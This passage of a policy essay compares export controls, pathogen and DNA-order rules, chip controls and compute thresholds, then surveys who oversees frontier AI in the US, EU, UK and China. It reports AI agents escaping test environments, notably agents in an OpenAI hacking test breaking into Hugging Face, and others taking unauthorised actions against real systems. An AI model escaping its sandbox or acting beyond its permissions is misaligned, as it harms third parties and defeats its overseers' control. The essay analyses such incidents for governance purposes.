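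The government also never worked out what each limit was for. The 1997 law required the president to report on all military uses of computers below a proposed new limit, but the report for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of the 172 uses that an earlier government-funded study had identified. Speed was also a poor guide to military danger. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a 958 MTOPS computer, and a country that wants to simulate a nuclear explosion also needs data from real tests, which governments guard closely. To set a sensible limit, the licensing office needed the same knowledge of uses that a control on inputs was supposed to make unnecessary.

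### Dangerous microbes and made-to-order DNA

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, bought plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning them was legal, and prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, for the false statements he made to get them. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used select agents.

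Today the list has roughly 60 entries, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. About 230 organisations are registered. The FBI checks every person who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten crops and livestock, and the two share the rest. Even this control on a short list of inputs involves three federal agencies.

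The programme helps the government keep track of who holds what, but does less to prevent misuse by people it has already approved. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. The rules also depend on samples being labelled correctly. Between about 2005 and 2015, an Army base in Utah sent out anthrax spores that it believed it had killed with radiation, so the receiving laboratories did not need to register. Some spores were still alive, and the shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

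Unlike uranium, microbes multiply, so a thief could grow a large supply from one stolen vial. Officials therefore have to control who has the organism and can learn little from tracking how much they have. Most of the listed organisms live in nature, where officials can't license access to them. The programme also makes useful research more expensive. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that the laws had raised research spending per published paper on anthrax and Ebola two- to fivefold.

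Some viruses can now also be made from synthetic DNA, without a stolen sample. Researchers in New York State assembled a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002, and a Canadian team reported in 2018 that it had done the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is much larger than poliovirus. Governments could therefore also apply controls to companies that make DNA to order.

To screen a DNA order, a company compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If there is a close match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether the request makes sense, and the company may refuse the order. The US health department published voluntary guidance on this in 2010. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a stricter framework, under which researchers with federal money would have to buy their DNA from suppliers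 that screened orders, verified customers, reported suspicious requests and kept records. Suppliers were to screen pieces of 200 or more genetic letters at first, and pieces as short as 50 from October 2026.

The purchasing rule took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, directing the same office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version. At the start of 2026 screening in the United States still depended largely on the companies' own policies, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require it by law, under rules written by the Commerce Department.

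Voluntary screening has serious gaps. In a test the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the rewritten versions most likely to work. These gaps are more a reason to improve screening than to abandon it, because suppliers can improve their databases. The harder problem is that screening against a list of known dangers doesn't control what customers do with unlisted sequences.

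### AI chips

AI chips seem to fit the conditions better than computers did in the 1990s. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the best, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, since it can use as much electricity as a city.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data just slowly enough to fall outside the rule. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In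 June 2026 it also used its export powers against released AI models, and by late 2026 it was considering sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, case by case.

Each of these redesigns was legal and gave Chinese buyers a weaker product, so the limit had an effect. But buyers can also avoid the limit altogether. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Chinese companies can also rent time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Renting poses the same difficulty as clusters, because a rule about shipping machines doesn't cover someone who gets the computing without receiving a machine.

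Congress is trying to close some of these routes through the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
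- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines and give allied countries 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

The defence bill's final text came out on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote within days. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom they quote, the MATCH Act is weaker than its original version, and the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill.

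The 18-month term is sensible because a ban that expires forces Congress to revisit the subject, whereas the MTOPS limits stayed in law long after every review had rejected them. The servicing and tracking rules also address conditions that the computer controls failed to meet, by bringing in the other supplier countries and following the chips after export. But whoever administers the ban will face a question like the one the Commerce Department never answered about computers, namely what China could do with a Blackwell chip that it can't do with enough H200s.

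### Counting the computing behind a model

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 attach duties to any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain number of operations, without limiting how many chips developers can buy. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would pass the first threshold after about 12 days and the second after about 116 days.

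| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| First duty | Tell the European Commission within two weeks | Publish a report on the model by the time of release |
| Main further duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |
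| Extra condition | None | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The state legislature |

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the amount of computing used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is part of a definition, and developers cannot contest it in this way, although a state department must recommend updates each year.

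The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation works best as a first filter. A developer knows the amount before training ends, can calculate it easily and is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They also cost so much that a computation threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Regulators can then spend their time testing the few models that remain, and base their decisions on the test results rather than on the amount of computation.

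Wang and colleagues are sceptical of rules on models, but accept that officials can verify the number, apply it in the same way to every developer, and act before a model is released. They would allow such rules only where rules on uses are impractical, where the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and where the benefits exceed the harm. The second condition is close to the definition of a source hazard.

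They also warn that a threshold can catch harmless work, such as climate modelling, and miss harmful work that needs little computing, such as running misinformation bots. The first objection has little force against the EU and California laws, which apply only to general-purpose models. The second is right, but it is a reason not to use a threshold as the only rule, which neither law does.

A more serious difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a model with that ability could then fall below California's threshold.

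This makes the threshold harder to set than the old limit on computers. As chips improve and spending grows, more models cross it. Epoch AI's estimates put one model above 10^25 operations in early 2023 and more than 30 by June 2025. A regulator that wants to watch only the frontier therefore has to raise the threshold, as the Commerce Department did with MTOPS. If it is worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, it has to lower the threshold every year, which will cover many more developers.

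Other methods separate a model's ability from its training:

- **Reasoning at run time.** Since late 2024 developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering. Spending more computing on each answer improves the results, but the legal count stops when training does. Chip controls still have some effect here, because answering takes chips too.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and pass on much of its ability for a fraction of the computing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computing that a developer uses to generate training data, which catches some of this.
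- **Open weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then run or alter the model without training it. Under the same guidelines, a person who alters a model generally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training computation.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between computing power and risk was too uncertain to support a fixed threshold. Her evidence is strong against the idea that a model below the threshold is safe, but weaker against the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. The developers who introduce new abilities have so far been those that train at enormous scale, and theirs are also the models that others distil.

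### Finding the parties and judging the uses

Input controls have been most useful administratively, in helping governments identify whom to oversee. The United States had no list of laboratories that held anthrax before Congress required one. The training thresholds likewise help a government identify which companies to contact, which it might otherwise learn only from press releases.

Input controls can also give governments time. GAO noted in 2002 that countries of concern had found it hard to build computers that fell between the old limit and the new one, so the old limit had been restricting their access to such machines. The length of the delay depends on what substitutes are available. The chip controls may have delayed Chinese developers by anywhere from months to years, and estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how many chips they have smuggled or rented. The delay is useful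 only if a government uses it, for example to prepare defences or write rules for how the technology is used.

An export office can't judge those uses. The Commerce Department tried to with computers, by asking buyers what the machines were for. In 1997 American officials found that a distributor in Hong Kong had sold a Sun Microsystems computer, without a licence, to a Chinese military research institute. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and in January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 checks. Even a perfect check would have shown only where the machine was and who was using it, not whether the program running on it was safe for a patient or fair to a borrower. The officials who issue chip licences have no authority over either matter.

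## Who oversees frontier AI now?

In most countries, the agencies that already regulated medicine and lending also decide whether an AI program is safe for a patient or fair to a borrower. Oversight of the underlying models is newer and varies much more. The European Union has given one office legal powers over general-purpose models. The United States has no federal law on them and relies on voluntary agreements, a few state laws, and powers that Congress created for other purposes.

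### American regulators and existing law

The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that diagnoses or treats patients, because federal law classes such software as a medical device. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from that category, including programs that suggest a treatment to a doctor who can check the reasoning independently. The same model may therefore need FDA review in one hospital product but not in another.

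A bank must give a rejected loan applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and the law makes no exception for a bank that can't explain its software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The Federal Trade Commission covers many of the remaining cases through its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

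Each of these agencies has authority over particular products, services or claims. None has general authority over how a developer trains a frontier model or tests it before release.

### A testing centre without powers

The federal body with the most expertise in frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates foreign ones. No statute gives it these jobs, and neither the developers nor other agencies have to act on its findings.

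*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year loan. The centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but the administration has repeatedly weakened its position. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

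Agencies with statutes can lose their leaders too, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, but unlike CAISI, they have legal duties that a president cannot take away without Congress.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which concerns models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, share the main work. In consultation with White House officials and NIST, which the order requires, they design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models meet that threshold.

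The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with selected partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

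The NSA is a reasonable choice because few other agencies know as much about breaking into computers. But it has a large part in designing the test and also decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes, and that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. The scheme also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills.

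The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 9 September a coalition asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders could not tell, for example, whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain because its institute tests American models.

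### Two models taken offline

Conner's description sounds odd for a voluntary scheme, but the government had already used stronger powers. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Mythos's cyber abilities had alarmed officials.

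American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut a model off for everyone to comply, which is probably why American customers lost access too. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies said the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

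The June executive order did not rule out this use of export law, because its statement about licensing applies only to the section it appears in and leaves export law unchanged. Congress wrote export law mainly to keep technology from rival countries. Here it served as the legal basis for controlling the core technology itself, whereas chip controls apply to an input.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision to block the models, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, his former AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. The Treasury secretary and the chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

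This account depends partly on unnamed sources, but Bloomberg also reported that technology executives complained about ad hoc decisions. Export powers let the government act without a new law. But the two companies had no published standard to meet, so they could not know in advance which model officials would object to or what would satisfy them.

### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks to which the companies agreed:

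1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt to hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

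Banks use a similar structure, but government examiners can inspect it and penalise a bank whose controls fail. The accord gives no public body that role. It creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is still more specific than a general promise to be careful, and an auditor's report could give a future regulator information to use.

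Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). By mid-October it had started work on a 120-day timetable and had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A task force can coordinate the agencies, but it needs a statute before it can fine a company for failing to report an incident.

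### Three state laws

In the United States, the main binding duties written for frontier developers are in state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

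New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's heaviest duties, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has placed a small horizontal agency inside a sector regulator experienced in supervising large companies.

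In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, which no earlier state law required.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so these laws probably work more through publicity than through penalties. Their future also depends on the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't by itself preempt them.

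### Europe's division between models and uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts different authorities in charge of AI models and their uses. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

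The European Union has come closer than any other government to having a single regulator for frontier models, its AI Office, but national authorities oversee most high-risk uses of AI, such as scoring loan applicants or screening job candidates. Each of the 27 member states must name at least one authority to police AI products on its market and at least one to supervise the private bodies that certify them. Ireland announced 15 authorities in 2025, nearly all of them existing regulators. Spain created a new AI agency in 2023, but the EU's AI Act normally leaves oversight of AI in lending to the country's financial supervisor.

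The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. So for now, the EU has stronger powers over models than over many of the uses the Act calls high-risk.

When one company makes both a model and a product based on it, the AI Office can supervise both. A national authority investigating a product can ask the AI Office to obtain the information it needs about the underlying model.

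Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests that a developer runs before release. The question became urgent in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached external systems during testing.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. On one reading, if a model breaks into another company's computers during an internal test, the Act does not apply until the developer sells the model. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects developers to manage serious risks from then on.

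Neither argument is conclusive. An accidental escape during a test is not obviously "real-world testing", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a product for its intended purpose. But once a developer sells the model in Europe, the AI Office can ask how the developer assessed the risks, including what went wrong in testing. The question is harder for a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

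### Britain's institute

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply a common set of principles within their own fields.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but can't order a developer to do anything. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair, because CAISI could have given its results privately to the government or the companies. The institute's influence also depends on its connections, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

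Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 occasions, across ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

### China's registration system

China requires many models to be approved before release. Under 2023 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The administration had registered more than 600 services by late 2025.

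China's assessments of AI models are in practice a licence, and they cover services for many different purposes. But the Cyberspace Administration is mainly an internet regulator, and the assessments focus heavily on whether a model produces politically forbidden content. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Other authorities still approve medical devices and cars. China therefore has a strong agency that covers one broad kind of harm across industries, but no single regulator for every use of AI.

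### Twenty countries without frontier developers

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined places with no frontier developer of their own, including Kenya, Japan, Britain and the EU. They searched laws, guidance and strategies as of 30 July 2026 for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

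Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these areas and eleven had rules in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each area. Binding law contained 22 per cent of the provisions. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than the technology. Bans on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

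This is good evidence that governments tend to add AI to the work of existing regulators, but weaker evidence that they do so because AI has many uses. Schwab and colleagues chose places with no frontier developer, and a government that can't license a foreign developer may have little choice but to regulate local users. The EU is the exception because developers want access to its large market. The study also excluded defence and national security, where the United States has placed much of its oversight of frontier models.

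### One model in a hospital, a bank and a car

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model, and three other companies build products on it. A medical software firm uses it to flag urgent chest scans, a bank uses it to score loan applicants, and a car maker uses it to interpret camera images for driver assistance.

| Step | Who has authority in the United States | Who has authority in the EU |
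|---|---|---|
| Training the model | No federal agency; California requires a published safety framework | AI Office, which the developer must notify |
| Testing before release | CAISI and the NSA, only if the developer agrees | AI Office, but the extent of its authority is disputed |
| Releasing the model | No one approves it; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | No one approves it; the AI Office can restrict it |
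| Scan reader in a hospital | FDA, usually before sale | A private certification body before sale, then the national medical device authority |
| Loan scoring in a bank | Banking regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | National financial supervisor and data protection authority |
| Driver assistance in a car | NHTSA, after sale | A national vehicle approval authority, before sale |

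In the European column, the financial supervisor already enforces banking law, but most of its role under the AI Act begins in December 2027. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules, under which one country's approval is valid throughout the EU.

If the developer releases an update that makes the model worse at reading dim images, the scan reader might miss a collapsed lung, and the car might miss a pedestrian at dusk. In the United States, the FDA could act against the medical product, and NHTSA could order a recall of the cars. Neither agency normally supervises the developer of a general-purpose model, and an investigation at one would not necessarily alert the other.

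In the EU, the developer must tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, and the AI Office can enforce that duty. This improves the chance that both companies hear about the problem. But the AI Office doesn't judge whether the scan reader is safe enough for patients or whether the car is safe enough for pedestrians.

A careful medical firm would keep using the old version until it had tested the new one, but a doctor who uploaded the same scan to the developer's general chatbot might get the new version immediately. Neither system usually treats the chatbot as a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so no medical regulator would have reviewed it.

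## How far does frontier AI resemble the earlier technologies?

A program that reads chest scans has to satisfy the same medical regulators whether or not it runs on a frontier model. Many people think lawmakers should regulate only the uses of AI in this way, and much of their evidence is historical. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that governments regulated the uses of earlier ones and left the technologies themselves alone.

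Brian Williamson, a telecoms policy consultant, makes nearly this argument in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He writes that steam, electricity and computing "were not regulated (though some applications were)", so governments should let AI flourish. He also argues that if a rule applies only to AI, a firm may keep using a person or an older machine for a job that AI would do more safely. A surveillance law that covers every database search, whether by a person or a machine, doesn't have this side effect.

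### The case for regulating uses

Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to the electric motor is the best-known version of the argument. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he credits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, with the idea that safety is a property of applications and not of models. Ng told a US Senate forum that regulators can say what they want from a particular application, for example that a medical device should be safe or that underwriting software should be fair. It would be hard to write such requirements for motors in general.

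Ng opposed California's SB 1047 in TIME in 2024, arguing that a developer can't guarantee how people will use its model, just as a motor maker can't guarantee that nobody will put its motor in a bomb. He preferred laws against particular abuses, such as a Senate bill on sexual deepfakes.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. Invention can be quick, but the other steps usually take decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working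 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so regulators should concentrate on its uses and will usually have time to do so.

A program sold by the software company Epic shows why it matters to know how a tool is used. The program was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Someone who knew how a ward works would be more likely to spot that mistake than an expert on algorithms.

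"AI as Normal Technology" argues that email filters are a better defence against fraud than limits on the model, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. It also favours several regulators over one in charge of everything, because a single point of control can fail all at once.

Wang and colleagues add that regulators can test a product much better than a general model. A tester can check a credit-scoring program against borrowers who have already repaid or defaulted. A general model has no single task, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may not predict well how it does a particular job after a customer has adapted it.

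They also use Europe's law on genetically modified crops to show what can go wrong when rules target a technique. Seed companies turned to mutating crops with chemicals and radiation, which the law exempted and which may be just as risky.

### Did governments leave the technologies alone?

The historical premise is only partly right. The federal government inspected steamboat boilers, and the National Institutes of Health set rules for all the recombinant DNA research it funded. Williamson's account is accurate for electrical appliances such as toasters but not for the grid, because state commissions controlled the price of electricity whatever people used it for. Computing fits the premise best, though the government restricted exports of fast computers.

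Even motors are not regulated only by use. Since 1997, American federal rules have set a minimum energy efficiency for many industrial motors. An inefficient motor wastes electricity whether it drives a pump or a conveyor belt, so the regulator has little reason to distinguish between them. Governments have often regulated a core technology when the harm was much the same in every use, or when it arose before any use.

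The argument therefore also needs the premise that nearly all of AI's hazards depend on how it is used. The history of earlier technologies can't establish this, because it is a claim about AI.

### A break-in that belonged to no sector

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm came from an internal test, not from a product that a hospital, bank or car maker was using.

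No sector regulator had obvious authority over the attack, because neither company was a bank or made medical devices or vehicles. Hugging Face called in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the official inquiries that had followed by November, from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Some of the attorneys general acted as a group, while those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana opened their own inquiries. All of these bodies have general powers and acted after the event.

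OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the break-in. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) points out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models. California's law was in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that definition probably doesn't cover the break-in.

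Three of its four categories require actual serious harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might not know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, yet a report is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate.

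Some observers think the incident calls for ordinary enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues argue that talk of "rogue" agents helps OpenAI, because its managers chose the goals, loosened the rules and let the tests continue after warnings. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. These critics are probably right about who should answer for the damage. But the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general don't normally inspect a company's test environment before something goes wrong, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

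Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two leading defenders of regulation by use, admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, and that the best approach is to defend against specific risks, with hacking now an urgent one. But they want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Both measures would apply to developers regardless of how customers use the models.

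The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, which also raised fears in the laboratory before there were products to regulate. Those fears faded, and NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978. Fears about AI could fade too, especially since the damage at Hugging Face was limited. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and still far from causing serious harm.

The evidence on AI has moved in a different direction, though. By 1978 researchers had largely dismissed the fear that a laboratory could start an epidemic, whereas the AI agents did, on a small scale, what people had feared, and two prominent sceptics became more worried. One incident can't show how large the danger will become, which is a reason to choose rules that officials can loosen easily, as NIH could with its guidelines, rather than limits fixed in a statute, like those on fast computers.

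### A few developers behind many products

The comparison with motors also blurs the difference between a type of machine and a particular product. Thousands of firms make electric motors, but a frontier model comes from one company, and hospitals, banks and car makers may all depend on it at once, as they might on a power station.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this, although they favour regulating uses. They describe a few companies with great market power, and estimate that training a large general model takes roughly 100 times as much computing as earlier systems did. They don't think these companies should escape responsibility for harm their customers cause.

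Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They cite this risk of concentration to argue against licences and other restrictions that would leave even fewer developers. The same risk is also a reason to check the shared models while there are only a few of them.

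The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) argues that regulating by use made sense when almost every AI system had one job, but that general-purpose models need a central regulator, partly because people can misuse them in so many ways.

Open weights are the main obstacle to relying on this concentration. By late 2026 the best models with published weights were only a few months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can run such a model without its developer knowing. A regulator that supervises the leading developers may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. The delay could still be useful if companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models can find.

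Restricting open models would also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect and respond to the July attack, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Covino and colleagues report that restrictions on closed frontier models had hindered Hugging Face's defence.

The number of developers may also grow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and that better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building models. But the cost of matching last year's abilities can fall while the cost of leading the field rises. A handful of developers could then remain at the frontier for many years while a growing number of others build models capable enough to do harm.

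### A motor that changes its job

A motor turns a shaft in both a blender and a dialysis machine, but the same AI model can write a children's story and then a computer program. Its user switches it between tasks by typing a sentence.

A general chatbot's job changes with what its user types. This makes it very different from a motor but less different from a computer, which also changes its job when someone loads a new program. With a chatbot, the user supplies the purpose rather than the software's developer. A company wrote the Therac-25's software to treat cancer patients, so the FDA knew whom to hold responsible. A general chatbot gets its medical purpose from the patient or doctor who types the question, so the FDA lacks its usual statutory basis for regulating it.

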